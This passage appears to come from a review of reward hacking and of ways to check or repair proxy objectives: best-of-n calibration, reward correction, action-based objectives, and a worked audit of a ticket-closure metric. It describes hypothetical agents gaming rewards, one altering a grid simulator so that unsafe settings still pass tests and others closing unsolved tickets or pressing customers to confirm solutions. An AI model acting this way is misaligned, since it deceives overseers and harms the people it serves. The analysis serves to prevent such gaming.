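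A designer cannot learn the correlation from either method. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, but they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose. Preparing for every reward with a low correlation may make a policy too cautious. They therefore tested a version that considers only rewards built from a known list of features, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from the list.

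### Stopping before the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needed a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and its caution lost a good deal of reward. A designer who can measure the true reward on a sample can choose the stopping point more precisely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this for *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n optimises the proxy more strongly.

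Suppose an answer's quality equals its percentile on the reward model's scores, except that the top tenth of answers are worthless because they exploit a flaw in the reward model. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the average quality of the chosen answer is

n/(n + 1) × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹.

This is 0.41 for one answer, 0.49 for three, 0.29 for ten and 0.10 for twenty. The average score rises throughout, so the scores alone don't show that three was the best number.

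Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n grows, average true quality either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It can fall at first and then rise, in which case stopping at the first decline would be a mistake. Their algorithm finds the turning point from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

A softer method picks at random among the n answers, favouring those with higher scores. One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy made misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, a well-tuned version of the softer method achieved about 10% more true reward than always picking the highest-scoring answer.

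One objection to calibration is that it needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger but more expensive model as the judge. This is reasonable if the judge is much more accurate than the proxy, but it is still a proxy itself, and the method can't detect a flaw that the two share. The turning point may also move if the questions or the language model change.

### Repairing the reward

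A designer can also correct the objective after seeing what it leads to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this with a method that keeps the original proxy and learns a correction to add to it. The agent trains on the current reward, and people compare its runs with runs of a reference policy. The method is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where it already ranks two runs correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's, because many proxies fail by rewarding bad behaviour too highly.

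In versions of the same four tasks, this method matched or beat every alternative that also lacked access to the true reward, and it needed fewer comparisons to perform well. The final policies outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random.

The comparisons came from a simulation based on the true reward, with some random errors, so the tests don't show how the method would perform if people consistently overlooked a particular kind of harm. A theorem guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the reference policy once its behaviour stops changing between corrections, but only if the comparisons contain no errors and cover every pair of possible runs. In the glucose task, training on the repaired reward for longer eventually made performance worse.

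Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a theoretical case for updating the objective as the world changes. In their model, a person rewards the features for which an extra unit currently adds the most value relative to how much of the shared limit it uses. In the content example, these are revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5, when the person revises the list. Each step improves the total as long as the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, and doesn't prevent the person from revising the objective. If the robot might waste resources without limit, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

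### Judging actions instead of outcomes

A more radical response is to stop maximising a measure of outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contrasts such measures with objectives that judge an agent's actions directly, for example by how closely they match what a person would do. An agent that imitates careful engineers has no incentive to find new ways to keep outages out of the statistics.

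Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The reward improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

They argue that a very capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe under almost any fixed measure of outcomes, because a safe one would have to contain too much information about what people want. One version of the proof lumps outcomes into classes whose members are equally good. The number of bits of information that the measure must contain is at least D/a. Here a is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given class, averaged over possible environments, for whichever class makes this highest. The quantity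 D is

t × log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)),

where t is the lowest acceptable value and q is slightly above the average value that results from maximising an arbitrary reward.

If t is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If an agent could reach any given class in only one environment in a million, the measure would need at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is a small amount of data. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement, because describing one outcome in full might take terabytes. But D itself would reach a terabyte only if q were about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but whether it is too large to meet in practice depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

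Lumping outcomes into classes reduces the requirement if a class is easier to reach than any one of its members. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because similar outcomes may all be unreachable in the same circumstances. That seems too pessimistic for a class such as "the grid stays on safely", which engineers can achieve in different ways in different conditions. The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one class gives no information about the value of another, but people and reward models generalise between classes all the time.

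Giving up measures of outcomes has a clear drawback, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward a system for curing it, but can't show the system which actions to copy. They also prove that, under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimisation does better than the best policy chosen without any information, even if the measure contains very little information about people's preferences. This supports stopping early or staying close to a trusted policy when a designer has to use outcomes.

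### Checking one objective: the share of tickets closed

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to answer customer support tickets and plans to reward it for the share of tickets it closes. The agent can close a ticket or leave it open for staff. We can check this objective before training, using rough values from 0 to 10.

The class "closed" contains tickets with a solved problem, worth 10, and tickets that the agent closed without solving anything, worth 0. The class "open" contains tickets that staff will handle, worth between 6 and 7 on average, depending on how hard they are. The closed class is broken because the open tickets rank between its best and worst members.

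The list should also include what the count leaves out. People who give up before opening a ticket appear in neither class, so the agent could raise its score by making the contact form harder to use. Solving a problem with a large refund counts the same as solving it with a sentence of advice. Wellman and Doyle warn that differences in other features can make values within a goal vary by more than any fixed limit. The simplest precaution is to deny the agent control of the form and cap its refunds.

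Next, we ask whether the agent can change the mix within a class. Staff may have solved 95% of the tickets they closed last year, which would make the closed share a good summary of their work. But the agent can close any ticket at any time, so that figure is weak evidence of what the agent will do. The agent has much less influence over the open class, because staff decide what happens to those tickets.

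The main concern is the score given to closed tickets. Their average value could be anything from 0 to 10, so any fixed score is off by at least 5 for some plan. The 2d bound then covers only differences of more than 10 points, which are impossible on this scale. An open ticket scored at 6.5 is off by at most 0.5.

We can look for a reversal by checking whether the agent can turn the best outcome in the unfavoured class into the worst outcome in the favoured one. Here it can, by closing a ticket that staff would have handled. The same problem arises even when the agent is trying to solve tickets. If it has a 50% chance of solving a ticket and closes it either way, the ticket is worth 5 on average, compared with about 6.5 if the agent leaves it to staff. The agent should try only when its chance of success is above about 65%, but the objective favours trying every time.

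The table compares two plans for 100 tickets, with open tickets truly worth 6 each.

| | Careful plan | Hasty plan |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 60 | 62 |
| Closed unsolved | 0 | 28 |
| Left for staff | 40 | 10 |
| True value per ticket | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Share closed | 60% | 90% |
| Share solved | 60% | 62% |
| Score with three classes | 8.6 | 6.85 |

Rewarding the share of tickets solved still ranks the hasty plan first, because it groups tickets closed unsolved with open tickets, which staff will handle. A better repair is to split only the closed class, scoring 10 for solved, 0 for closed unsolved and 6.5 for open. The largest error is now 0.5, so choosing the plan with the highest score loses at most 1 point per ticket. By Skalse and colleagues' theorem, some reversals will remain if the agent can act at random and the new score is not equivalent to the true value, but they can't cause a larger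 loss. The experiments with merged reward-model scores suggest that grading every solution on a continuous scale would add little unless the grades tracked real differences.

The new class needs the same check. If "solved" means that the customer clicked a button to confirm it, the agent can change the mix of true and false confirmations by pressing people to click. As long as no more than 10% of the confirmations are false, the average value of the class stays between 9 and 10. We can then score the class at 9.5, with an error of at most 0.5.

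Staff can test this by reviewing a random sample of the agent's own tickets. If they find 10 unsolved problems among 200 confirmed solutions, the estimated rate of false confirmations is 5%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That is low enough, but they should repeat the review as training continues, because the agent may become better at getting confirmations than at solving problems.
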